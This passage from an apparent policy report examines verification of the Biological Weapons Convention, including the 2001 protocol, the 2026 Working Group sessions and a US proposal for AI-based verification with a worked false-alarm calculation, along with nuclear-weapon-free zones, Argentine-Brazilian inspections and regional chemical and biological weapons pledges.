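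Several of the states that cause most concern do report. The Soviet Union submitted forms from the start, while Biopreparat was operating. The Washington Times (2025) describes an American government report alleging that China's submissions left out two military biological warfare laboratories, in Beijing and Lingbao, and research on marine toxins. China denies having a weapons programme. Nobody has the authority to settle the dispute, because the BWC has no procedure for checking a state's submission against the laboratories it describes. Reports from all 189 members would make the exchange more useful, but they would not rule out another secret programme like Biopreparat.

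### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, most members wanted to strengthen the convention. Government experts identified 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations began in 1995 on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. By spring 2001, the chair, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

Under the draft, states would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous agents. A new international organisation would have sent staff to randomly selected declared sites and asked questions when a declaration looked wrong. Any member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or a particular site, declared or not.

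In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. Washington made three main arguments. The protocol would not catch cheats, because too many places can do weapons work and a violator would use one it had not declared. Visits would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. Some states would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

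Supporters, including the European Union's members, argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, as routine inspection does for chemical weapons. They did not claim that inspectors would find every hidden laboratory. A false declaration would also have been a breach in itself, and much easier to prove than hostile intent.

The American argument about detection is strong for a small, undeclared laboratory but weak for anything resembling the Soviet programme, much of which sat in large institutes that the draft would have required Moscow to declare. The worry about secrets was real, but the draft let hosts restrict what visitors saw, much as the chemical treaty does. Washington may also have objected for a reason it did not stress, which is that some of its secret biodefence projects would have been awkward to explain to visitors. The New York Times revealed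 such projects, including the Nevada plant, in September 2001.

Other countries were obstacles too. Russia wanted lists and quantities of agents that other negotiators thought would weaken the general ban, while Iran and others pressed for looser export controls. Because the United States refused, these governments did not have to decide whether to accept the result. At the end of 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

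In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) points to opportunities that negotiators did not have in the 1990s, in open sources and in microbial forensics, the study of where a germ came from. He also sees a gap between what is technically possible and what member states think about it.

### The Working Group created in 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the convention's ninth review conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. The group has seven topics: international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for states that face an attack, and the convention's own organisation and finances. The conference gave it 60 working days over four years.

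Many developing countries care most about Article X, which promises wide access to biology for peaceful purposes, and they are reluctant to accept new controls without progress on it. The draft report therefore pairs two new bodies, one for science advice and one for cooperation, and delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other.

*The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, explains how science advice would work. A large Review Group of experts would discuss developments, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 would write them up. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, normally at 60 days' notice. Such a group could look at AI-designed viruses within months, whereas review conferences meet only every five years. Member states still disagree about who could set one up.

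The cooperation body would have a small Steering Group, a larger Advisory Group and a fund to pay for assistance, such as training and equipment.

The draft's only proposal on verification is another forum, an open-ended working group that any member could join to discuss possible measures. The tenth review conference would have to approve the group in 2027. By February 2026 the members agreed that it should exist but not on its scope. The United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which covers sharing technology. Checking whether rich countries share technology is very different from looking for weapons, so this dispute could occupy the new group for a long time.

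### How the consensus rule works

The Working Group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text and, in practice, delay almost any sentence. A machine transcript published by the United Nations (2026) covers one morning of the February session, when delegates discussed examples of the assistance that states might offer. Russia wanted to describe the examples as "deployable capabilities". Germany objected that some assistance cannot be deployed, citing an intensive-care room it had once equipped abroad, and Britain agreed. The French delegate was still waiting for instructions from Paris. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, begged delegates not to turn the text into a "Christmas tree". The members adopted the passage the next day in a package of four paragraphs.

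The rule can also stop a meeting. In December 2025 the annual meeting of the parties opened and closed on the same day because Russia objected to the procedure, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

A serious argument for consensus is that a verification system rejected by Russia, China or the United States could not inspect the countries most able to make these weapons. But consensus is also required for minor administrative decisions, where a state loses little by being outvoted. Members disagree on whether the new bodies should also need consensus, and on whether the annual meeting should be able to take decisions or leave them all to the review conference held every five years.

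### The August 2026 session

The Working Group met again from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a poor start. Delegates had marked much of the draft in yellow, meaning they had agreed on it informally. Meyer, the chair, expected them to confirm it quickly and turn it green, but several reopened passages they had already accepted. He ended the first day early and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

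The talks then improved, and by the end of the week 93.5 percent of the text was green or yellow, up from 75 percent in February. But delegates had just shown that they might reopen yellow text, and even the green text is provisional, because no state has to honour its agreement to any paragraph unless all states accept the whole text. The remaining 6.5 percent also contains the issues that members have disputed for decades.

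One unsettled question is whether verification has to be legally binding. Some states insist that only binding verification works, while others would combine binding rules with voluntary measures. The United States questioned the wording on the opening day. Delegates did agree on most of the subjects that the future verification group might discuss.

Another dispute concerns sanctions and refused export licences, which UN documents call "unilateral coercive measures". Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, while exporters want to keep the final say over sales that might contribute to a weapon. Delegates agreed on one paragraph by recalling what earlier review conferences had said, but left some of the remaining text unresolved.

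The dispute over funding was more surprising. The United States objected to the cooperation fund accepting money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions and finds broad support for the draft almost everywhere else. But its daily accounts show that the United States was also isolated, on donors and on language about choosing experts from all regions and both sexes. Meyer remarked that Iran and the United States had at last found something to agree on when both asked for more time on the same paragraph.

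The group will hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of parties will follow from 14 to 16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many states would then pay for another four years of talks. He reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder about a different forum. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose ban on use could support work on investigations and science advice.

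Talks on autonomous weapons, also run by consensus, ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years. A success in December would give BWC verification much the same result, but would also move members closer to creating two new permanent bodies.

### The American proposal for AI verification

While the Working Group argued over wording, the United States appeared to offer a faster route to verification. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump promised an American-led campaign to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was remarkable because the US government had ended the protocol talks. NTI, which has applied machine learning to nuclear proliferation, called the attention to biological weapons welcome and timely.

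Officials have since described something much vaguer. In October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion topic.

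The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, gives a detailed and unimpressed account of the event. DiNanno said that AI could strengthen the way states carry out the convention and might eventually support verification. He listed these uses: filling in and improving the yearly reports, flagging worrying research, watching supply chains, detecting outbreaks early, tracing their origin and screening DNA orders. The last paragraph of his speech returned to verification but did not connect it to AI. The other American speakers hardly mentioned verification and avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system. Zanders found no background paper for either the speech or the event. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

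A verification system needs data, a result and someone to judge the result. The table lists what American officials said in 2025 alongside the uses of AI that Smith and colleagues examined in their March 2026 study for SIPRI.

| Question | American statements | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What data would go in? | Yearly reports, research, supply chains and DNA orders, none of them tied specifically to verification | Records that a laboratory, exporter or government already holds |
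| What would come out? | Flags on worrying research, but no stated finding on compliance | Inconsistencies and unusual patterns for a person to check |
| Who would judge? | No one named | The laboratory, its national regulator or the reporting government |

The hardest question for Washington is who would judge compliance. If American agencies ran the model, chose its data and announced its findings, other governments would treat those findings as American intelligence. An international body would need staff, money and rules for hearing the accused state's side, and the convention's members have not created one. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that such a system would depend on multilateral cooperation for its legitimacy and that people would still have to decide whether a state had complied. Georgetown Security Studies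 Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI can help members compare information but cannot create a verification regime that they have not agreed to.

Officials may have turned a slogan into a list of workable measures. The measures DiNanno named are sensible, and several could begin without a treaty. But together they amount to better administration and disease surveillance, while the speech promised a way to enforce the ban.

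### The more modest tools in SIPRI's study

Smith and colleagues treat AI verification as largely untested and spend most of their study on more routine tasks. Many laboratories now keep digital logs of who enters, which samples leave the freezer and how much of each material they use. A model can learn a laboratory's normal patterns and flag departures, such as an unusual run of withdrawals. Drug manufacturers and other regulated industries already use software in this way. A person then has to find out whether the cause was a mistake, a new project or something worse.

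AI could also help with the yearly reports, which are hard to compare from one year to the next because they arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text. A language model could extract the names of laboratories and laws, put them in a standard format and flag, for example, a facility that was listed last year but is missing from this year's draft. The government could then correct the report before sending it. Smith and colleagues found that no one had yet used AI for BWC reporting, although governments and research institutes had shown interest.

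They also examine distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no one can alter without leaving a trace. A ledger could prove that a government had not rewritten a document since a certain date, but not that the document was true when it was entered.

All these tools rely on information that the laboratory or the government supplies, so they mostly help honest people avoid errors and show that they have done so. A secret programme would keep its real records elsewhere. The study acknowledges these limits and warns that AI could deepen disagreement over compliance unless states first agree on which data to use and how to contest a result. It also notes that many developing countries lack the digital systems these tools require, and suggests addressing this through cooperation under Article X.

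### Why most alarms would be false

A verification system would have to search publications, trade data, satellite images and other sources for signs of weapons work anywhere in the world, because it could not rely on the information laboratories chose to supply. It would then have the same problem as the OPCW's proposed warning signs, because weapons work is so rare that even if the system were very accurate, most of those it flagged would be innocent.

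Suppose that the world has 100,000 biological laboratories and that five of them are illicit. An AI system flags 90 percent of the illicit ones, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Then:

True alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alarms: 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 1,004.5 ≈ 0.45 percent

Only about one alarm in 220 would be real. Making the system sensitive enough to catch all five illicit laboratories would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.5 percent. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 4 percent of alarms would be real, and at 0.01 percent, about 31 percent would be.

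It would also be impossible to tell from the number of alarms whether weapons work was going on. The system would produce about 1,004 alarms with five illicit laboratories and 1,000 with none, and the total would vary by more than that difference from one run to the next by chance alone.

These assumptions are generous, because no one could justify a claim of 90 percent sensitivity. To measure it, developers would need many confirmed examples of modern weapons laboratories, and they have hardly any. Most known programmes predate digital records. The few examples are also ones that somebody discovered, so a model trained on them might miss programmes that are better hidden. A government that knew which signs the model relied on could also avoid producing them.

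False alarms would also do political damage. Among a thousand of them, any government could find several on a rival's territory and announce that a neutral machine had detected a weapons programme. The accused state could correctly answer that more than 99 percent of the alarms were wrong, even if it was violating the convention.

### What would make an alarm useful

Detecting a rare condition requires a series of checks, each using different evidence. Doctors, for example, follow a cheap screening test with a better one before they operate. A second program that analyzed the same publications would probably flag the same innocent oddities as the first.

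For the 1,004 alarms above, analysts might first compare each one with separate records, such as purchases, staffing and the laboratory's stated purpose. Someone could then privately question the government and the laboratory about the remaining cases, and experts could visit laboratories whose alarms were still unexplained. The table uses invented rates for the share of laboratories that stay under suspicion after each step. These are 90 percent of illicit laboratories and 5 percent of innocent ones after the records check, 90 and 20 percent of those remaining after the questions, and 80 and 2 percent of those still remaining after the visits.

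| Step | Illicit laboratories still under suspicion | Innocent laboratories still under suspicion | Share that are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screening | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| Analysts compare separate records | 4.1 | 50 | 7% |
| Questions to the government and laboratory | 3.6 | 10 | 27% |
| Visit | 2.9 | 0.2 | 94% |

On these figures, experts would make about 14 visits and find roughly three of the five illicit laboratories. That would be an excellent result for an organisation much smaller than the one that inspects chemical plants. The estimate for the questions is probably too optimistic where the government runs the laboratory, since officials would have prepared a good answer, but that answer would give visitors specific claims to test. The early steps would have to stay confidential to protect innocent laboratories and give guilty ones less warning.

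Iraq in the 1990s shows that such a sequence can work. UN inspectors suspected a biological weapons programme for several years, while Iraq admitted only to defensive research. The inspectors traced Iraq's imports and found that it had bought far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could plausibly use. Iraq's explanations did not account for the excess, and in July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents for weapons. No single purchase proved that the programme existed. The inspectors obtained the admission because they could demand records, question officials and return to the same buildings.

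They had those powers because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed them, whereas BWC members would have to grant them voluntarily. The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 contained most of the measures needed to follow up an AI alarm, including a procedure for asking questions, visits, and investigations on request. The United States has not said whether it would accept them now. The draft before the members in December would leave that question to the proposed verification group, which could not start before 2027.

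## How nuclear-weapon-free zones are verified and enforced

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed to let inspectors investigate suspected violations. Governments have accepted nuclear inspections more readily, and more than a hundred states have also joined regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from their territory. Proposals for regional bans on other weapons usually copy these nuclear-weapon-free zones, especially the one that the Treaty of Tlatelolco created in Latin America and the Caribbean in 1967.

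Governments negotiated that treaty in response to the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group in Washington. They wanted to keep out foreign missiles as well as prevent each other from building bombs. The global Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 deals mainly with preventing more countries from getting the bomb. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. But the United States has kept bombs in allied European countries for decades and maintains that the NPT allows this. A zone treaty forbids its members to host nuclear weapons.

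### The parts of the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The amended text, reproduced in *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. The definition excludes a rocket that carries the device if the two can be separated. This definition depends mostly on what an object can physically do, so it is easier to apply than the purpose test in the chemical and biological conventions.

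Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco lets members set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals this way. Argentina and Brazil long took the article as permission to develop their own nuclear explosives, while other governments replied that any such device would also work as a weapon.

The ban applies to members' land, territorial waters and airspace. The treaty also defines a much larger area, extending far into the Atlantic and Pacific, which becomes part of the zone once all eligible states and the relevant outside powers have accepted their obligations. Members must use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They must prevent anyone from testing, making, storing or deploying nuclear weapons on their territory, and they may not take part in these activities elsewhere.

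The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of the checking through "safeguards", which are meant to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state reports what it holds, and inspectors compare this with plant records and their own measurements. Each member must start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of ratifying the treaty, and the agreement should normally take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. Members also declare twice a year that nothing forbidden has happened on their territory. A cheating government would make the same declaration, but the IAEA can check it against independent evidence.

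The treaty also has a regional agency in Mexico City, known by its Spanish initials as OPANAL. All 33 members belong to its General Conference, which meets every two years, and five of them form a Council that can act between meetings. If a member suspects another of a violation, the Council can authorise OPANAL's secretary-general to ask for an explanation, and can ask the IAEA for a special inspection. Under the original treaty the Council could arrange such inspections itself, but members left them to the IAEA in 1992, partly because Argentina and Brazil worried about industrial secrets.

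Special inspections have not worked well against a determined government. When the IAEA demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

If OPANAL's General Conference finds that a member has broken the treaty, it can draw attention to the breach and recommend a remedy. It reports a violation that might endanger peace to the United Nations, the Organization of American States and the IAEA. The treaty sets no penalties, so any sanctions would have to come from individual governments or the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear powers has a veto.

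### What the nuclear powers promise

Two protocols extend the treaty to states outside the region. In Protocol I, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands agree to apply the ban in the territories they control within the zone. In Protocol II, the five nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, a pledge called a negative security assurance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, all five have ratified Protocol II, and the Soviet Union was the last to do so, in 1979.

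The promise has exceptions. The International Peace Institute's *Tables of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* (2010) records that the United States reserved its rights of transit and said its assurance would not apply if a member attacked it with the support of a nuclear-armed ally. Other nuclear powers also made reservations.

Nobody inspects the nuclear powers' ships. In 1982, British warships carried nuclear depth charges toward the Falkland Islands, which lie inside the zone mapped in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Britain acknowledged this only in 2003, and said it had not broken the treaty because the weapons never entered the islands' territorial waters. OPANAL, the agency that oversees the treaty, had no way to check this at the time.

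No inspector could verify a nuclear power's assurance about how it will behave in a future war. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) describes the assurances partly as a form of recognition. A nuclear power that ratifies a protocol accepts that the region has chosen to organise its security without nuclear weapons. Ratification makes a later nuclear threat more embarrassing, but a government fighting for its survival might not care.

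### The other four zones

The later treaties adapt the same model. Samuel and colleagues give the membership and ratifications as of April 2026:

| Region and treaty | Opened | In force | Members | Nuclear powers that have ratified the promise not to attack | Who runs the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (Tlatelolco) | 1967 | From 1969, state by state | 33 | All five | OPANAL |
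| South Pacific (Rarotonga) | 1985 | 1986 | 14 | Britain, China, France, Russia | Pacific Islands Forum |
| South-East Asia (Bangkok) | 1995 | 1997 | 11 | None | A commission of foreign ministers |
| Africa (Pelindaba) | 1996 | 2009 | 43 | Britain, China, France, Russia | African Commission on Nuclear Energy |
| Central Asia (Semipalatinsk) | 2006 | 2009 | 5 | Britain, China, France, Russia | Yearly meetings of the members |

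The United States has signed but not ratified the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. The figure of 11 for South-East Asia includes Timor-Leste, which joined the regional association ASEAN in October 2025. Shortly before that, ANTARA News reported only that Indonesia hoped Timor-Leste would sign the nuclear treaty at the coming summit.

The South-East Asian zone has no assurances mainly because it covers its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the nuclear powers want their ships to move freely there. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister said that China had promised to sign without reservations (TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*). Malaysian state media reported that Russia had also agreed, while the United States was still studying the matter.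 At its May 2026 summit, ASEAN was still inviting any nuclear power to sign if it first confirmed in writing that it would do so without reservations (ASEAN, 2026).

Anger over nuclear testing shaped the South Pacific treaty, which is also meant to keep radioactive waste out of the region. China's missile test in July 2026 showed how much military activity the treaty does not restrict. According to *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026), the missile could carry a nuclear weapon but had a dummy warhead. Australia and New Zealand accused China of undermining peace in the region, and China replied that the launch was consistent with international law. There is little basis in the treaty for their objection because, like Tlatelolco, it bans nuclear explosive devices but not missiles that can be separated from them.

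The African and Central Asian zones suggest that strong IAEA powers matter more for verification than a strong regional office. Africa's commission has a wide mandate, but its secretariat dates only from 2015, and Samuel and colleagues report that it needs more money and staff to check members' reports on the ground. Central Asia has no permanent office, but its treaty is the only one of the five that requires every member to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared places.

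A regional office is useful for handling suspicions before they become disputes. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that Latin American governments often take nuclear concerns first to OPANAL, the regional agency. Central Asian governments, which have no such office, have had trouble finding and checking documents they had already signed.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

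For more than twenty years the Treaty of Tlatelolco did not apply to Argentina and Brazil, the two Latin American countries with the most advanced nuclear programmes. Argentina had signed but not ratified it, while Brazil had ratified it but refused to waive the condition that every other eligible state and the nuclear powers join first. Both rejected the NPT as unfair to states without nuclear weapons.

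Under military rule, each country secretly developed uranium enrichment outside IAEA safeguards. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same technology can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Historians doubt that the two countries were racing each other to build a bomb, but neither could be sure of that at the time.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved before inspections began. In 1979 the two countries settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which led to informal meetings between technical experts, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. When Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, it told Brazil's president first. Brazil likewise told Argentina before making its own announcement in 1987.

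Argentina returned to elected government in 1983, and a civilian president took office in Brazil in 1985. That year the two presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, jointly declared that their nuclear programmes were exclusively peaceful. Sarney toured Argentina's secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's in 1988. Through these visits, scientists on each side got to know the other's people and equipment, though the visits could not prove that nothing was hidden elsewhere.

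In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug at an air force base, apparently for a nuclear test. Two months later Brazil and Argentina set up a common accounting system for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. In July 1991 they renounced all nuclear explosive devices, which ended the argument about peaceful explosions, and created a joint inspection agency, ABACC.

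A further agreement in December 1991 brought in the IAEA and entered into force in March 1994 (Marzo, 2021). The Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for both countries that May, and they joined the NPT in 1995 and 1998.

### Why outsiders believed the inspections

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. It runs the common accounting system for all nuclear activities in both countries, chooses inspectors and evaluates their findings, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Most of them work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC for particular inspections.

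According to an article on the cross-inspections in Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors are naturally motivated to stop a neighbour from getting the bomb. They also know what to look for, because they are specialists from a country with similar plants. Neither government could easily demand intrusive access without accepting the same at home.

If Argentina and Brazil both wanted to hide something, however, their shared inspections would not reassure other countries. Their 1991 agreement with the IAEA addresses this by having the IAEA reach its own conclusions, though it must take ABACC's findings into account. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes joint inspections by the two agencies.

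A speaker in a conference session on designing ABACC (Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*) called the arrangement "very complicated" because so many bodies had to deal with each other. The designers had first wanted something like Euratom, the European nuclear agency, which deals directly with plant operators. Argentina and Brazil instead kept their national authorities, which sit between the operators and ABACC. The duplication costs money, but anyone trying to cheat would have to deceive several sets of officials.

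The article in Nuclear Engineering International reported that neither country intended to accept the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA lacks the wider access it has in Central Asia. In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA argued over how much inspectors could see of the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant. Brazil said it was protecting its technology. They agreed to keep parts of the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors check the material going in and out.

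The same article overstates the effect of the nuclear agreements when it credits them with a tenfold increase in economic cooperation. The two countries also founded the trade bloc Mercosur with Paraguay and Uruguay in 1991, and their elected governments had been seeking closer economic ties for years. ABACC probably owed as much to this reconciliation as it contributed to it. Its inspectors confirmed a decision that both governments had already made, which is much easier than uncovering a programme that one of them was determined to keep.

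### How much the zones caused

Most members of the five zones never had a nuclear weapons programme, so their compliance says little about the effect of the treaties. The more revealing cases are the states that had weapons or were working towards the ability to make them:

| State | When it gave up the weapons or the option | When the zone treaty arrived |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Had dismantled its six bombs by 1991 | Opened in 1996, in force in 2009 |
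| Argentina and Brazil | Renounced nuclear explosives in 1990-91 | In force for both in 1994 |
| Kazakhstan | Returned the last Soviet warheads to Russia in 1995 | Signed in 2006, in force in 2009 |
| Libya | Abandoned a secret programme in 2003 | Signed in 1996, in force in 2009 |

In the first three rows, disarmament or renunciation came before the zone. Libya's case is more damaging to the zones' reputation, because Libya signed the African treaty and kept trying to build a bomb for years afterward. That treaty was not yet in force, but the NPT was, and Libya was violating it.

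The zones also get credit for some of what the NPT achieves. Nearly all their members belong to the NPT, which already requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Without the zone treaties, inspectors would still visit most of the same plants under the same agreements.

Samuel and colleagues accept that the zones have not solved the central problems of nuclear weapons, but argue that their main benefit lies in the future. They write that by the time the African treaty opened for signature, governments saw it as a way to lock in South Africa's disarmament. If a later South African government changed its mind, it would have to break with its neighbours as well as the NPT. It would also have to explain any withdrawal, which would alert other states before it had a weapon. Leaving Tlatelolco is harder politically than legally, since a government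 can withdraw on three months' notice.

This reply is plausible, especially on hosting another state's nuclear weapons, which the zones prohibit and the NPT does not. Kazakhstan and Belarus both gave up Soviet weapons in the 1990s, but only Kazakhstan later joined a zone. In 2023 Belarus agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons, which Kazakhstan could not do without breaking its treaty. This one comparison cannot establish that the treaty kept Russian weapons out of Kazakhstan, because Belarus also depends much more on Russia.

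Much of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the zones. Samuel and colleagues drew on consultations with zone officials, who can be expected to speak well of them. The submission by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), also says that zones build trust and enhance security. The last full UN study dates from the 1970s. A group of experts is preparing a new one, and in May 2026 the UN's disarmament chief discussed the group's work so far (Nakamitsu's *Opening Remarks at Side Event*, 2026). The new study would be most useful if the group looked for decisions that governments would have made differently without a zone.

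### What nuclear inspectors can count

All these checks rest on the fact that a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs in nature in useful amounts. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Plutonium is produced in reactors and must be separated from the used fuel. Fewer than 20 countries have plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and these plants are expensive and hard to build.

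Inspectors can also measure the material. For a given period, they compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should have 450 left. If inspectors measure 449, one kilogram is unaccounted for, which could easily be a measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a first bomb, so an 8-kilogram gap would need an explanation.

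The method becomes less reliable at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's threshold. Inspectors therefore take inventory more often and use cameras and seals to tell whether anyone has moved material between inventories.

Accounting also works only for material that inspectors know about. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site. That failure led to the Additional Protocol. Secret nuclear plants are hard to run without leaving traces, because they need unusual equipment and can release particles that inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Making germs or most toxic chemicals requires no equivalent of fissile material, which every nuclear weapon needs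 and only a few plants can make.

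## Regional bans and cooperation on chemical and biological weapons

Governments have made regional commitments on chemical and biological weapons since the 1950s, although these weapons have no equivalent of fissile material for inspectors to count. Most of these commitments were short declarations that nobody verified. The only regional treaty with verification now under negotiation would cover the Middle East, and Israel is not taking part in the talks.

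### West Germany's renunciation of 1954

In 1954 the Western allies wanted a West German army to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union. Nine years after the war, France and other neighbours wanted limits on that army's weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pledged that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The governments attached his pledge to a protocol to the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 defence pact that they were turning into the Western European Union.

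An annex defined the forbidden weapons partly by purpose, an early form of the general purpose criterion. It covered equipment designed to use poisons or harmful organisms for military ends, and the poisons and organisms themselves, but exempted quantities needed for peaceful civilian use.

The protocols also created an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check that West Germany kept its word. Opatowski (2023), in *Addressing Chemical and Biological Weapons Challenges*, cites this as a case of states arranging verification among themselves without a global system. But the checks were fairly weak. Inspectors visited chemical plants but needed each company's consent, because the member states never brought into force a convention on the legal rights of private companies. The agency apparently never carried out biological checks.

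Adenauer's undertaking also had gaps. He renounced making the weapons but did not rule out other countries keeping theirs in West Germany, and the US Army stored nerve agent shells there until 1990. The undertaking did not cover companies' activities abroad either. In the 1980s, the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. A West German court jailed the head of the company in 1990 for export and tax offences.

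### The European zones of the 1980s

In 1982 an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme proposed a zone free of chemical weapons in Europe, beginning in the centre of the continent. In 1985 West Germany's opposition Social Democrats and East Germany's ruling party published a joint draft for such a zone. States in the zone would have cleared their territory of chemical weapons, including those of their allies, and accepted international inspection. East Germany and Czechoslovakia then formally invited the West German government to negotiate. In December 1985 Bulgaria and Romania proposed a similar zone in the Balkans.

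West Germany's government and its main allies rejected a regional zone, arguing that it would distract diplomats in Geneva from the global ban they were already negotiating. Verification in the zone would have been almost as difficult to negotiate as global verification. An army could also have moved its shells just outside the boundary and brought them back within hours. Supporters replied that a zone would let governments try out inspections on a small scale.

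The objection about moving weapons back was strong, because both alliances had plenty of room to store shells outside the zone. No one can know whether a zone would have delayed the global ban. But Central Europe got what the zone's supporters wanted without a zone. The United States removed its chemical weapons from West Germany in 1990, under an understanding that President Reagan and Chancellor Kohl had reached in 1986, and negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1992.

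The argument that regional bans distract from global negotiations is weaker for biological weapons today. It assumes that those negotiations might soon succeed, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing whether to create a group to discuss verification. Experts at the workshop Opatowski describes said global deadlock should not hold back a region, noting that Latin America agreed to its nuclear-weapon-free zone before the global Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) existed.

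### The Mendoza and Cartagena declarations

In September 1991, Argentina, Brazil and Chile signed a declaration in Mendoza, Argentina, pledging not to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical or biological weapons. Uruguay and other neighbours joined later. The first three signatories also intended to set up inspection arrangements in their own countries until the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, but according to Opatowski the agreement "was never enforced".

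In December 1991 the presidents of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela followed with a declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, renouncing nuclear, chemical, biological and toxin weapons. They did not arrange any inspections.

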